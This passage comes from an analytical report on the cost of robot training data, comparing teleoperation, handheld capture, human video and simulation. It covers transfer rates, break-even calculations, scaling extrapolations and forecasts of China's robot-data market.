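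The team also compared policies on the bowl task, each trained on demonstrations that took eight hours to collect. One policy used 160 robot demonstrations. Another used 80 robot and 400 human demonstrations, plus 400 simulated episodes, and its success rate in new scenes was 45 percentage points higher. Its success rate was also 35 points higher than that of a policy trained on 160 robot demonstrations and 400 simulated episodes. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

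Fang and colleagues did not count the simulation toward the eight-hour budget because it ran in parallel and needed no operator. At their average speed, 400 episodes take 2.4 GPU-hours and cost at most $7, compared with about $300 for eight hours of an American operator's time. Leaving out the work of building the simulated tasks matters more. The team used an existing simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, but a company with an unusual product or machine might have to model it first.

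A saving in robot data can overstate the saving in labour. After training on both other sources, a policy with eight robot demonstrations did as well in new scenes as one trained on 160 robot demonstrations alone. It used a twentieth of the robot data, but the 500 human demonstrations took about five hours to record, so total collection time fell by only about a third, from eight hours to roughly 5.4.

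### How many generated demonstrations replace a real one

The DemoFoundry experiments come closest to measuring this directly. Wang and colleagues trained the π0.5 robot model to place a can on a tray, stack blocks and put a pen in a holder. Each success rate below comes from 90 trials on a real two-armed robot.

| Training data per task | Average success |
|---|---:|
| 50 real demonstrations | 62.2% |
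| 50 simulated, with plain images | 27.8% |
| 25 simulated, with realistic images | 42.2% |
| 50 simulated, with realistic images | 60.0% |
| 100 simulated, with realistic images | 77.8% |
| 200 simulated, with realistic images | 85.6% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, with plain images | 63.3% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, with realistic images | 82.2% |

About 56 demonstrations with realistic images match 50 real ones, estimated by interpolation, which gives a transfer rate of 0.89. With a ten-point margin of error on the real-data result, the rate could be from about 0.6 to 1.3. This rate applies only to 50 real demonstrations, because the team did not test other amounts of real data alone. As in the tests of handheld data, π0.5 had already been trained on robot data before the experiment.

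The gains began to level off after 100 demonstrations. Doubling from 25 to 50 and from 50 to 100 each added 17.8 percentage points, while doubling from 100 to 200 added only 7.8. The gains may have slowed partly because the robot was getting closer to 100%.

Simulated demonstrations with plain images added almost nothing to real data. Adding 100 of them to 50 real ones raised one policy's success rate by 1.1 points and lowered that of a second type of policy by 1.1 points. Sets of 50 simulated demonstrations produced 27.8% success with plain images and 60.0% with realistic ones. Both sets contained exactly the same movements, so the images alone explain the gap. Rendering therefore provides much of the system's value, though it also accounts for most of its cost.

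Maddukuri and colleagues got much better results from ordinary simulated images. They trained policies for six tasks on 20 or 50 real demonstrations each. Adding simulated data raised average success from 45.3% to 83.2%. Success at one task, closing a cabinet door, rose from 10% to 100%, and excluding that task reduces the average gain from 38 percentage points to 27.

They used far more simulated data, which may explain the difference. On a task of moving objects from a counter to a sink, 50 real demonstrations gave a success rate of 44%. Adding 500 simulated demonstrations raised it to 53%, and adding 10,000 raised it to 67%. The first 500 added nine points and the next 9,500 added 14.

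The proportion of simulated data used in training also mattered. For moving a cup, the best policy drew 99% of its training examples from simulation and succeeded 95% of the time. At 99.9%, success fell to 60%, slightly below the 65% from real data alone. Putting the simulated camera in the wrong position also lowered success on this task, to 70%. A developer may have to train and test several versions to find a good mixture of real and simulated data, and robot trials take staff time.

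Extra real data can also stop helping. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a robot hand that learned from 10,000 simulated trajectories and varying amounts of real data. Success levelled off at 93.3% after 200 real trajectories. Real data alone never exceeded 73.3%, so the transfer rate has no finite value at 93.3% success.

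### When generation pays for its fixed costs

An extra simulated hour is cheap because the software can reuse the same scene, objects and program with no operator present. Whether the whole project saves money depends on how many demonstrations share the fixed costs, and on how much real data they replace. Let F be the fixed cost of a task, g the cost of each extra generated demonstration, p the cost of a teleoperated one, and k the transfer rate per demonstration. Generation breaks even at this number of demonstrations:

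N = F / (k × p − g)

If k × p is no greater than g, generation never breaks even. The table applies the formula to two of the systems above, first with their reported costs and then with a hypothetical $1,000 added for engineering work on one task.

| System and teleoperation price | F | g | k | p | Break-even | With $1,000 of engineering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Real2Sem2Real*, Chinese station cost | $1.25 | $0.003 | 0.11 | $0.30 | about 40 | about 32,000 |
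| Wang and colleagues, US cost | $9 | $0.765 | 0.89 | $2.42 | about 7 | about 720 |
| Wang and colleagues, highest Chinese price | $9 | $0.765 | 0.89 | $1.24 | about 26 | about 2,900 |
| Wang and colleagues, lowest Chinese price | $9 | $0.765 | 0.89 | $0.62 | never | never |

The formula treats k as constant, but k falls as the gains level off. The break-even points that include engineering costs are therefore too low, even though they already far exceed the number of demonstrations that helped in these experiments. Wang and colleagues saw smaller gains by 200 demonstrations, and the largest set in *Real2Sem2Real* had 2,000. A company could not recover $1,000 of engineering on one such task, but it could if the same work served hundreds of tasks.

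Faster processors would mainly help Wang and colleagues' system. If processing were free, it would become cheaper than even the lowest Chinese price after about 16 demonstrations. *Real2Sem2Real* would save almost nothing, because its processing is already so cheap. Its users would gain more from a higher transfer rate or from a method that handles soft and hinged objects without new engineering.

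## The methods compared in one currency

The table combines prices and experimental results to give the cost of a useful hour, which is the cost of an accepted hour divided by its transfer rate. Each figure is a wage, a production cost, a sale price or an estimate built from reported figures. The costs already account for rejected recordings, so the last column does not adjust for yield again. An empty cell marks a missing measurement.

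| Data | Yuan per accepted hour | Kind of figure | Yield | Transfer rate per hour | Extra robot data | Yuan per useful hour |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Teleoperation, two-person Chinese station | 485 | estimate | 31% of paid hours | 1 | none | 485 ($72) |
| Teleoperation, Chinese market | 500–1,000 | sale price | | 1 | none | 500–1,000 ($75–149) |
| Teleoperation, American station | 850–1,270 | estimate | 25–38% of paid hours | 1 | none | 850–1,270 ($127–190) |
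| Handheld, Chinese collector | 92 | estimate | 85% | 0.3–0.35 | none in post-training | 260–310 ($39–46) |
| Handheld, Chinese market | 100–300 | sale price | | 0.3–0.35 | none in post-training | 290–1,000 ($43–149) |
| Handheld, mixed with robot data | 92 | estimate | 85% | about 2 | 50 demonstrations per task | about 46 ($7) |
| First-person video, home collectors' pay | 20–45 | wage | about 80% | | | |
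| First-person video, lightly prepared | 100–300 | sale price | | | | |
| First-person video, prepared to order | 600–800 | production cost | | | | |
| First-person video, converted to robot video | 730–1,230 | estimate | | 0.9–1.1 | 3.8 hours per robot | 660–1,370 ($99–204) |
| Simulation from one filmed demonstration | under 7 | estimate | | 0.11 | none | about 60 or less ($9) |
| Simulation with realistic images, DemoFoundry | 690 | estimate | | 0.89 | 1,884 videos to train the video model | 780 ($116) |
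| Simulation with realistic images, DataFarm | 720 | production cost | | 0.4–0.7 | one episode per task | 1,020–1,790 ($153–267) |

The market prices for video have no matching transfer rate because the experiments used the researchers' own footage and software. The closest substitute is to take raw footage at its market price and add the cost of converting it with Lee and colleagues' software, which takes about 48 GPU-hours, or 630 to 930 yuan, per hour of footage. The converted video was about as useful as teleoperation data and costs about as much.

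The rate of about 2 for mixed handheld data reflects demonstrations that are about as useful as robot demonstrations and about twice as fast to record. It is probably too high, because Wang and colleagues did not test the 50 robot demonstrations in the mix separately. The lowest simulation figure covers only rigid objects and leaves out engineering. Like the DemoFoundry figure, it also assumes that generated and teleoperated demonstrations last equally long.

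Differences in length matter a good deal for *PyRUA-DataFarm*, which compares generated data with teleoperation on five two-armed tasks. The first hour of generated data for a task costs $107 and each further hour $81. The researchers compare these costs with a Chinese quote of about 800 yuan ($119) for an hour of teleoperation and their own estimate of $290 for American labour alone. After training on 100 generated episodes per task, the robot succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 after training on 100 teleoperated episodes. It succeeded in only 26 after training on the same simulated movements with ordinary simulator images.

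Cost per hour makes generated data look cheaper than it is, because generated episodes last 36 seconds on average and teleoperated ones 11 to 28. For all five tasks, 4.9 hours of generated data was therefore as useful as 2.0 to 3.4 hours of teleoperation, which gives the transfer rate of 0.4 to 0.7.

Comparing costs per episode avoids the problem. The researchers report 36 to 65 seconds of operator time per teleoperated episode. Under their assumptions about wages, supervision and rejected recordings, American labour costs $1.07 to $1.70 per accepted episode, compared with $1.06 for a generated one. At the Chinese quote, a teleoperated episode costs $0.36 to $0.93. Generation has a clearer advantage when the robot's surroundings change. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the robot trained on generated data succeeded 87 times, while the one trained on teleoperated data succeeded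 46 times.

Teleoperated hours, the unit of this comparison, also vary in value. *SiMDex* (2026) tests a method for finding human videos that resemble a robot's demonstrations. When the researchers doubled the robot data to about 25 hours by adding lower-quality early recordings, success with robot data alone fell from 50.9% to 40.8%. With the human videos included, about six hours of robot data did as well as 25. Although each result rests on only five trials per task, a buyer comparing video with the 25-hour set would have overestimated the video's value.

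### Break-even transfer rates

Other data is cheaper than teleoperation once its transfer rate exceeds the ratio of the two prices:

break-even k = price of an accepted hour of other data / price of an accepted hour of teleoperation

| Price of other data | Teleoperation at 500 yuan | At 750 yuan | At 1,000 yuan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 yuan | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 300 yuan | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
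| 600 yuan | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 800 yuan | 1.60 | 1.07 | 0.80 |

The top two rows cover the range of prices that 易 found for data recorded without a robot, so the threshold for that data is between 0.1 and 0.6. The bottom two rows cover the cost of fully prepared video, which needs a rate between 0.6 and 1.6.

The handheld rate of 0.3 to 0.35 comes from the four tasks in *HiFi-UMI*: wiping, shirt folding, storing a remote control and sorting food. It exceeds the lower thresholds but not the higher ones. If teleoperation costs 500 yuan, handheld data for such tasks is worth buying only below about 150 to 175 yuan.

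For pick-and-place, Lee and colleagues' rate of 0.9 to 1.1 is above every threshold in the top two rows. At that rate, prepared video at 600 yuan would also be worth buying when teleoperation costs 750 yuan, but not when it costs 500. This assumes that a supplier's preparation works as well as the researchers' conversion, which nobody has shown.

A rate for contact-heavy tasks can also be estimated from measurements in *FOMI*, which describes a robot-free device that lets the demonstrator feel the forces on the tool. Success reached 59.1% with 50 robot-free demonstrations per task and 78.4% with 100, compared with 70.5% with 25 teleoperated ones. Interpolation suggests that about 80 robot-free demonstrations would match the 25 teleoperated ones, so each is equivalent to about 0.31 of a teleoperated demonstration. Collectors worked 2.1 times as fast without the robot, so an hour of active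 robot-free collection is equivalent to about 0.67 hours of active teleoperation.

That rate exceeds the thresholds for data priced at 100 to 300 yuan, but those prices are for ordinary recordings, and a device with force feedback may cost more to use. Teleoperation is faster, taking about 30 minutes for the 25 demonstrations compared with 45 minutes for the 80 robot-free ones. If teleoperation needs a second person, though, robot-free recording takes less labour.

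Many other experiments give a rate per demonstration but not the demonstration lengths needed to convert it to an hourly rate. In *EgoHumanoid-V2*, the rate for pulling a curtain was about 0.25 per demonstration. That would equal 0.6 per hour only if an hour of human recording contained 2.4 times as many demonstrations as an hour of teleoperation.

A laboratory that makes its own recordings can compare labour instead. In *EgoHumanoid* (2026), an earlier project, human recording was only about twice as efficient as teleoperation, so a human demonstration must be at least 0.5 times as useful as a teleoperated one to match it for the same labour. Fan and colleagues found a ratio of 5.3 for folding clothes, which lowers that threshold to 0.19.

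American wages also make the alternatives more attractive. A buyer who can import data at Chinese prices and would otherwise pay $127 to $190 for an hour of American teleoperation needs a rate of only 0.08 to 0.35 for lightly prepared data. Fully prepared video needs a rate of 0.47 to 0.94, and the pick-and-place rate exceeds that in nearly every case.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The first row of the next table uses production costs in China. The teleoperation cost is for the two-person station, and handheld data has a transfer rate of 0.32. Prepared video costs 700 yuan and has an assumed transfer rate of 1, which favours video. Each later row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

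| Assumption | Teleoperation | Handheld | Prepared video |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 485 | 290 | 700 |
| Collectors' and checkers' wages double | 750 | 540 | 730 |
| Teleoperation yields 4 accepted hours a shift | 300 | 290 | 700 |
| Teleoperation yields 1 accepted hour a shift | 1,210 | 290 | 700 |
| Handheld yield falls from 85% to 50% | 485 | 490 | 700 |
| Preparation costs 60% less | 485 | 290 | 340 |
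| Transfer rates halve | 485 | 580 | 1,400 |
| Teleoperation must supply a third of the useful hours | 485 | 355 | 630 |

All figures are yuan per useful hour.

Yield can change the ranking. A teleoperation station that gets slightly more than four accepted hours from a shift costs less per accepted hour than handheld capture, but one that gets only one is the most expensive option. Handheld capture loses its advantage if half its recordings fail. Before comparing quotes, buyers should therefore ask how many hours each supplier's customers have accepted.

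Whether video can compete depends on the cost of preparing the footage. A 60% cut in that cost, the size of the saving JD.com reports, takes video from well above the cost of teleoperation to well below it. Unprepared footage costs about 100 yuan an hour, but its transfer rate is unknown and could be close to zero for post-training.

Halving the transfer rate makes a useful hour of handheld data more expensive than one of teleoperation. At these costs, the two methods break even at a transfer rate of 0.19, and several measured rates are uncertain by nearly a factor of two. Doubling wages leaves handheld capture cheapest and makes teleoperation and video cost almost the same. This calculation understates the cost of video because it does not raise the cost of labour in preparation.

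A method that also needs some robot data saves less, but it still costs less than teleoperation alone, as long as the robot also learns from that data. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, 20 robot demonstrations and 100 videos did almost as well as 60 robot demonstrations, so a third of the useful data still had to come from the robot. If handheld capture needed the same share, its saving over teleoperation would fall from about 40% to 27%.

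The share can be smaller. Yang tested a humanoid on closing a laptop. Trained on ten teleoperated demonstrations, it made no progress. Adding 200 videos raised its success rate to 55%, above the 45% it reached with 50 teleoperated demonstrations alone. The videos therefore replaced at least 40 demonstrations, or a fifth of a demonstration each, but only when the first ten were also in the training set.

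Robot data used only to build a tool is a fixed cost. The conversion software of Lee and colleagues needed 3.8 hours of teleoperation for one robot, worth about 1,840 yuan ($274) at the station's cost. If converted video cost 340 yuan per useful hour, the buyer would need about 13 useful hours to recover this. At 700 yuan, the buyer would never recover it, because the video would cost more than teleoperation.

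Simulation can also require a fixed setup time. In *DREAM* (2026), software reconstructs a scene and plans 50 demonstrations, then generates variations of them. The first variation was ready after 36 minutes for putting a block in a bowl and 95 minutes for packing fruit. Generation became faster overall than teleoperation after 73 demonstrations of the block task and 168 of the fruit task. Most of the extra delay came from the planner, which succeeded every time on the block task but only 62% of the time on the longer fruit task. A team that needs 100 demonstrations would therefore save time by generating them for the block task, but not for the fruit task.

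### Why equipment cost is a poor guide

Published comparisons of recording methods often leave out most of these costs. Yang compares the cost of equipping one collector, defined in the supplementary material as the total investment needed for one participant. Yang counts web video as free and assumes that collectors using the phone system already own a phone. The right-hand column of the next table spreads the equipment cost over three years for teleoperation and one year for the other methods. It assumes 264 working days a year, with 2.5 accepted hours a day for teleoperation, 3.4 for handheld capture and 3 for human video.

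| Method | Equipment per collector | Equipment per accepted hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teleoperation | over $50,000 | over $25 |
| Handheld capture | $300–800 | $0.33–0.89 |
| Phone on a neck mount | under $20 | under $0.03 |

Teleoperation equipment costs at least 2,500 times as much as a neck mount, but the difference in equipment cost is only about $25 per accepted hour. Fully preparing an hour of video costs $75 to $104, so a buyer who needs that preparation can spend more on video from a $20 mount than on data from a $50,000 robot.

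Equipment cost also doesn't measure what the robot learns. Yang added 200 phone videos to 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four tasks, with the same equipment cost for each task. The success rate rose from 45% to 75% for picking and placing, from 45% to 95% for closing a laptop, and from zero to 20% for pushing a bowl and pouring seeds into it. It stayed at 10% for folding a scarf, which Yang attributes to delays in the robot's hardware.

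The figure is still useful for planning how many people can record at once. A million dollars buys 20 of Yang's teleoperation set-ups or at least 1,250 handheld ones.

Other comparisons have different gaps. Lee and colleagues count labour, which is much closer to cost, but leave out computing. Ma and colleagues describe preparing human video as a one-time computing cost that developers can automate. Each recording needs processing only once, since several buyers can share the result, but every new hour of footage needs its own processing.

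*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, arranges the methods by how easily they scale and how closely they match a robot. Handheld data sits between human video and teleoperation, much as it does in this report's price comparison. The survey gives no prices, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether a closer match is worth paying for. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) says that amounts of robot data and human video can't be compared universally, because datasets overlap and their sizes are counted in different ways.

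### Which data to buy for which purpose

Most of these methods used robot data at some stage, even if only to build the software or pretrain the model, but robot data was not always necessary. In *HiFi-UMI*, a model with no earlier training on robot actions learned from handheld data alone and nearly matched the version trained on teleoperation. The best data to buy depends on the use, because some uses need variety and others need a close match to the robot or a record of force.

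| Purpose | Buy first | Buy next | Usually poor value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pretraining | Varied first-person video with light preparation | Handheld recordings from many places | Repetitive teleoperation at a fixed station |
| Fitting a model to one robot | A small amount of teleoperation on that robot | Handheld data with a matching gripper, or generated demonstrations of rigid objects | Video prepared for one buyer |
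| Contact-heavy tasks | Teleoperation, including corrections | Robot-free recordings with force feedback | Ordinary video with no record of force |

The ranking for pretraining is based on variety and low prices because no experiment gives a transfer rate that would hold for every developer. Variety should include kinds of movement and contact as well as places and objects. In *HiFi-UMI*, pretraining on 4,000 hours of handheld data reduced errors in predicted actions by 41% on ten unfamiliar tasks. The benefit depended more on whether the data covered a task's kind of physical interaction than on whether it contained the same objects. Another thousand hours of wiping tables would therefore probably help less with inserting plugs than a smaller set of insertion recordings would.

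Fitting a model to one robot often takes so little data that the fixed costs matter more than the hourly price. Ten hours of teleoperation cost about 5,000 to 10,000 yuan ($750 to $1,490) in China, so a company with one task may do best to buy those hours rather than build a conversion or simulation system. A company with hundreds of tasks has more reason to invest in such a system, or in handheld devices that carry its robot's own gripper. Fang and colleagues found that human recording and simulation were each about five times as fast as teleoperation, so the time saved adds up over many tasks.

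The evidence is thinnest for contact-heavy work. The *FOMI* result suggests that robot-free recording can teach such work but needs about three times as many demonstrations. Ordinary video seems less suited to it, since a camera can't measure how hard a hand presses. 易 gives the example of a sewing worker who judges by touch whether the cloth is aligned and adjusts the pressure. A robot trained on video of that work would have to learn how hard to press from some other source.

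## How much robot capability more spending on data can buy

NVIDIA has published the data mix for GR00T 2, so the table shows what that mix would cost at the Chinese market rates 易 found. The brokerage Guosen Securities gives similar price ranges, except that it puts unlabelled first-person video at only tens of yuan an hour, according to a summary of its report in 金融界's *国信证券：具身数据为物理AI核心资产 模型迭代孕育数据产业市场* (2026) ("Guosen Securities: robot data is a core asset of physical AI").

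| Data in GR00T 2's pretraining | Hours | Yuan per hour | Cost in yuan | Cost in dollars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First-person human video | 403,000 | 100–300 | 40–121 million | $6–18 million |
| Handheld capture | 10,000 | 100–300 | 1–3 million | $0.1–0.4 million |
| Teleoperation | 23,500 | 500–1,000 | 12–24 million | $1.8–3.5 million |
| Total | 436,500 | | 53–147 million | $8–22 million |

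NVIDIA's actual spending is unknown. If it had paid 600 to 800 yuan an hour for video prepared to order, the total would have been 255 to 349 million yuan ($38 to $52 million). Teleoperation makes up 5% of the hours but 16% to 22% of the cost in the table.

According to 易, GR00T 2's average progress was 20 percentage points higher when it was trained with all of the human video than with none of it. At these prices, each point cost roughly 2 to 6 million yuan on average ($0.3 to $0.9 million), excluding computing and staff, though the last points probably cost much more than the first.

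The data for adding a task afterwards costs almost nothing. GR00T 2 reached 95% on new tasks with five demonstrations, which took less than three minutes to record and would cost at most 50 yuan ($7) per task by teleoperation.

### Where the 100-million-hour figure comes from

TMTPost cites an industry estimate that developers hold about 500,000 hours of high-quality training data, and that even 100 million hours may be too few for robots to show general ability. It names no author and gives no calculation, so the estimate is best read as a guess about scale.

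| What the buyer pays for | Yuan per hour | Cost of 100 million hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Home collectors' pay alone | 20–45 | 2–4.5 billion yuan ($0.3–0.7 billion) |
| Lightly prepared human data | 100–300 | 10–30 billion yuan ($1.5–4.5 billion) |
| Teleoperation | 500–1,000 | 50–100 billion yuan ($7–15 billion) |
| Video prepared to order | 600–800 | 60–80 billion yuan ($9–12 billion) |

There are enough people to record 100 million hours in a year. About 126,000 people could do it if each filmed three accepted hours a day for 264 days, and JD.com hopes to recruit several times that many. Collecting the same amount in a year by teleoperation would need about 150,000 robot stations.

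CAICT has published a smaller estimate with its working. 桐 (2026), in *具身智能市场将破1万亿，浙江已建成训练场数量最多* ("Embodied-AI market to pass 1 trillion yuan; Zhejiang has the most training sites"), sets out the steps:

1. A robot model with a breakthrough like ChatGPT's would have 55 billion parameters.
2. By the scaling laws of language models, it would need about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data, or 20 per parameter. (A token is the unit of data a model reads or predicts.)
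3. A robot makes eight control decisions a second, each worth about three tokens, so an hour of data holds 86,400 tokens.
4. Dividing 1.1 trillion by 86,400 gives about 12.7 million hours. That is a year's output from 21,200 robots, each producing two useful hours a day on 300 days.

At teleoperation prices, those hours would cost 6.4 to 12.7 billion yuan ($0.9 to $1.9 billion). By the same calculation, 100 million hours would suit a model with about 430 billion parameters.

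The weak step in CAICT's calculation is the count of three tokens per decision, which covers the robot's actions but ignores everything the model could learn from the images. Counting 24 tokens per decision would cut the requirement to 1.6 million hours. Such conversions are rough. A note on the investment platform Webull equates GPT-3's training text with 11 million hours of robot data. Potter puts that text at about 300 billion tokens, which implies about 27,000 tokens an hour, less than a third of CAICT's rate. CAICT's calculation also assumes that a scaling law for text holds for robots and that all the data comes from robots.

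Guosen Securities bases its long-run estimate of how much data robots will need on cars. It estimates that Tesla's fleet had driven for about 6 billion hours by 2024, when the company's driver-assistance software improved sharply, and argues that robots would probably need more. But that total includes hours that were never used for training, so it is weak evidence of how much data the software needed.

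### What each doubling costs

Measured scaling laws are a better guide to the value of extra hours. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, each doubling of human video lowered the error in the robot's predicted actions on new tasks by about 0.00053. The next table shows this trend extrapolated to more hours, at 200 yuan each, the middle of the market range.

| Collection grows from | To | Cost of the new hours | Predicted loss on new tasks |
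|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 1 million yuan ($149,000) | 0.0199 |
| 20,000 hours | 40,000 hours | 4 million yuan ($597,000) | 0.0188 |
| 80,000 hours | 160,000 hours | 16 million yuan ($2.4 million) | 0.0177 |
| 320,000 hours | 640,000 hours | 64 million yuan ($9.5 million) | 0.0167 |
| 50 million hours | 100 million hours | 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) | 0.0128 |

Each row shows the same improvement, but the last costs 10,000 times as much as the first. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 100 million hours would cost 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) and lower the loss by 37%.

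Ma and colleagues measured only up to 5,000 hours, so only the starting point of this table lies within their range. The 640,000-hour figure is 128 times that limit, and 100 million hours is 20,000 times it. EgoScale's results followed a similar curve up to 20,000 hours, and according to 金融界, the developers of a model called Dyna-2 saw clear improvement as they went from thousands of hours of human video to a million. These results make it less likely that improvement stops abruptly before a million hours, but they don't show that the slope stays the same, and there is no comparable evidence for 100 million.

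Price cuts enter the same formula. A budget S at price p buys S/p hours, so

L = a − b ln(S) + b ln(p)

Halving the price of data lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the budget. Either change moves the loss only one step down the curve, and steady progress would require another halving of the price or doubling of the budget for each further step.

How much a lower loss improves task success also depends on the length of the task and the cause of the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot fails 1% of its steps and better training cuts this to 0.5%. Success rises from 82% to 90% on a 20-step task, and from 13% to 37% on a 200-step task. If the remaining failures come from a weak gripper, better prediction may not improve success at all.

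### The optimistic case

NVIDIA based its April release of GR00T N1.7 on the premise, stated in its announcement, that "human data is the most scalable source of robot intelligence". The evidence for this is the EgoScale curve and, since November, GR00T 2's gain from human video.

Optimists also expect supply to grow quickly. Mifeng's chief executive, Yao Maoqing, told 徐 (2026), in *具身智能存巨大数据缺口：谁来采，谁在买？* ("Embodied AI's huge data gap: who collects, and who buys?"), that building more data factories one by one cannot take the industry from a million hours to 100 million, and that it may have to use crowdsourcing. Yao imagines people recording their skills for pay as flexibly as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers work now. He has an interest in this happening, because Mifeng makes the cameras and runs such a platform, but Figure and JD.com are already building similar networks. The motion-capture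 company Noitom also told 易 that single customers' orders are growing from tens of thousands of hours towards a million.

Prices should fall as supply grows. 中财网's *物理AI加速落地 数采扩容引爆机器人量产飞轮* (2026) ("Physical AI speeds up as data collection expands") reports a brokerage forecast that the price of an hour of high-quality first-person data will drop from about 500 yuan now to 259 yuan in 2030. By the formula above, that drop would have slightly less effect than doubling the budget.

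The number of demonstrations needed per task matters more to this case than the price. If a pretrained model needs only five demonstrations, developers can spread the cost of pretraining over every task that customers later add.

### The sceptical case

TMTPost takes the opposing view that no formula gives the number of hours needed to make a robot smart. Much of the new footage is repetitive. Although Yao sells data by the hour, he told Xu that a million hours of the same task may have little training value, and that large customers turn down collections full of housework and folded clothes. This matters for budgeting because the logarithmic law came from footage chosen for its variety, so a buyer who doubles a collection by adding similar footage should expect a smaller gain than the law predicts.

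Combining separate collections also doesn't always help. According to Yao, a company that mixes first-person data from several suppliers often gets no benefit from training on it, and the only short-term remedy is to buy from one or two. Large suppliers would benefit from that advice. Still, if the problem is common, each developer could be able to use far less data than the industry collects, even if the total reaches 100 million hours. Older footage may lose value too. At the start of 2026, suppliers could sell video from phones and action cameras, but leading customers now commonly ask for two lenses, depth measurements and 60 frames a second.

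The lack of force and touch data is a narrower problem. Guosen Securities says touch data remains scarce because a device has to record it during contact, and processing old video cannot recover it. This limits what video can teach robots about sewing or fitting a plug far more than what it can teach them about clearing a table.

The cost of preparing the data is a more direct threat to the budget. 智东西's *具身智能的数据困境，不只在数量* (2026) ("Embodied AI's data problem is about more than quantity") says that processing can cost three to five times as much as collection. If capture costs 100 yuan an hour, capturing and preparing 100 million hours would cost 40 to 60 billion yuan ($6 to $9 billion), somewhat less than the table's figure for video prepared to order. Automation could reduce the cost of preparation, and JD.com says it already has.

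A company can buy a million hours of footage faster than it can find out which part of it helped, because testing on real robots is slow and takes longer as the gains get smaller. A team comparing a policy that succeeds 70% of the time with one that succeeds 73% needs about 1,800 trials of each before the margin of error is as small as the difference. At one minute a trial, those 3,600 trials take 60 hours on a robot.

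Some failures have nothing to do with data. Yang, for example, blamed hardware delays for the lack of progress at folding a scarf. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, says in TMTPost that every input and output on a robot can introduce errors, which keeps success rates down.

There is good evidence that varied human video improves pretraining, and the cost is modest by the standards of large AI companies. Sceptics of spending more on data have the better argument about reliability, because the last few failures on a task often come from contact, hardware or rare events that another hour of kitchen footage won't contain.

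### Zheshang Securities' forecast

The brokerage Zheshang Securities forecast in October that the market for collecting robot data will grow from 2.1 billion yuan ($313 million) in 2026 to 19.3 billion ($2.9 billion) in 2027 and 174.1 billion ($26 billion) in 2030. First-person data would account for 102.8 billion yuan of the 2030 total. 易, who reports these figures, says they are for the neutral scenario and are based on assumptions of strong demand growth and falling prices.

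Revenue grows 83-fold in the forecast. If prices also fell by 48%, as the forecast in 中财网 expects for first-person data, buyers would have to buy about 160 times as many hours in 2030 as in 2026. At 259 yuan an hour, first-person data alone would come to nearly 400 million hours in a single year.

Other forecasts disagree with this one, partly because they cover different things.

| Forecast, in billion yuan | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
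|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zheshang Securities, data collection | 2.1 | 19.3 | 174.1 |
| Brokerage report in 中财网, data collection | 5.3 | | 79.8 |
| Guosen Securities, robot data | | about 10 | |
| QYResearch, data-collection centres worldwide | 9.4 | 12.9 | 33.1 |

The QYResearch row is calculated from the 2024 market size and growth rate that 智东西 gives. Guosen's figure of 10 billion yuan doesn't match its own inputs. Demand approaching 100 million hours in 2027, at several hundred yuan an hour, would come to tens of billions of yuan. A total of 10 billion implies a price of 100 yuan an hour, or about 33 million hours at 300 yuan.

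Zheshang's starting figure may be too low. Maxinsights alone expects annual recurring revenue of about $250 million in 2026, which is 80% of Zheshang's figure for the whole market, though Zheshang may be counting only China. A higher starting figure would make the growth less extreme, but it would not make the 2030 total more likely.

The 2027 total of 19.3 billion yuan is the easiest to check. JD.com wants 10 million hours over two years, and 5 million hours a year at 300 yuan each would come to 1.5 billion yuan. Figure has promised $1 billion (6.7 billion yuan) for data and computing. Even if Figure spent all of it on data, the two companies would account for less than half of the total. Several more buyers would have to commit similar sums within a year to make up the rest.

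By 2030, robots would also have to generate enough revenue to pay for the data. Zheshang forecasts that data collection will amount to about 170 billion yuan that year. That is 17% of the trillion yuan that Morgan Stanley, cited by 智东西, expects China's entire embodied-AI market to reach around 2035.

Diminishing returns could raise or lower spending on data. Developers will keep paying to double their data if each gain in capability is worth more to them than the last, for instance because a robot needs 99% reliability rather than 95% to replace a worker. The market could then grow as fast as Zheshang expects. If developers can start from a free model such as GR00T 2 and add a few demonstrations, they may stop much sooner, and the market would fall short of the forecast because robots had improved.

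### Robots that record data while they work

A robot that does paid work can record its own training data, and the customer covers part of the cost. In the estimate for a Chinese teleoperation station, the robot and its repairs cost 309 yuan a shift. If a working robot earns half of that and records two useful hours a day, the figure CAICT assumes, each hour of data costs about 77 yuan ($12), plus storage and checking. The data would be nearly free if the robot earned the full 309 yuan.

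The forecast in 中财网 depends on this source. It projects that demand for new data will rise from 10 million hours in 2026 to 540 million in 2030, with working robots supplying 54% of the 2030 total. That is 292 million hours, which would take about 490,000 robots at CAICT's figure of 600 hours per robot a year. The same forecast puts humanoid sales at 2 million in 2030, so the numbers are consistent, but the reasoning is circular because customers will buy the robots only if they work well, and the robots are supposed to improve by working for customers.

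Developers themselves have to pay for the training a robot needs before it can enter a real workplace. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot company Robotera, told Yicai Global that a robot needs to reach about 70 out of 100 before it starts work, and can then improve to 90 or more on the job. Robotera's parcel-handling robots were not very accurate on their first day and took several months to improve. Xi expects later robots in similar workplaces to need only weeks.

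Progress in practice is uneven. At the World Robot Conference in August, two robot arms from X Square Robot sorted mixed parcels at up to 1,816 an hour, according to China Securities Journal's *从炫技到干活 从分歧到共识* (2026) ("From showing off to doing the work"). JD.com, which has more than 3,600 warehouses, has opened its logistics sites to robot companies. But Zheng Xiaodan, who runs the embodied-AI business at JD.com's retail arm, says the robots' pace and accuracy still need work.

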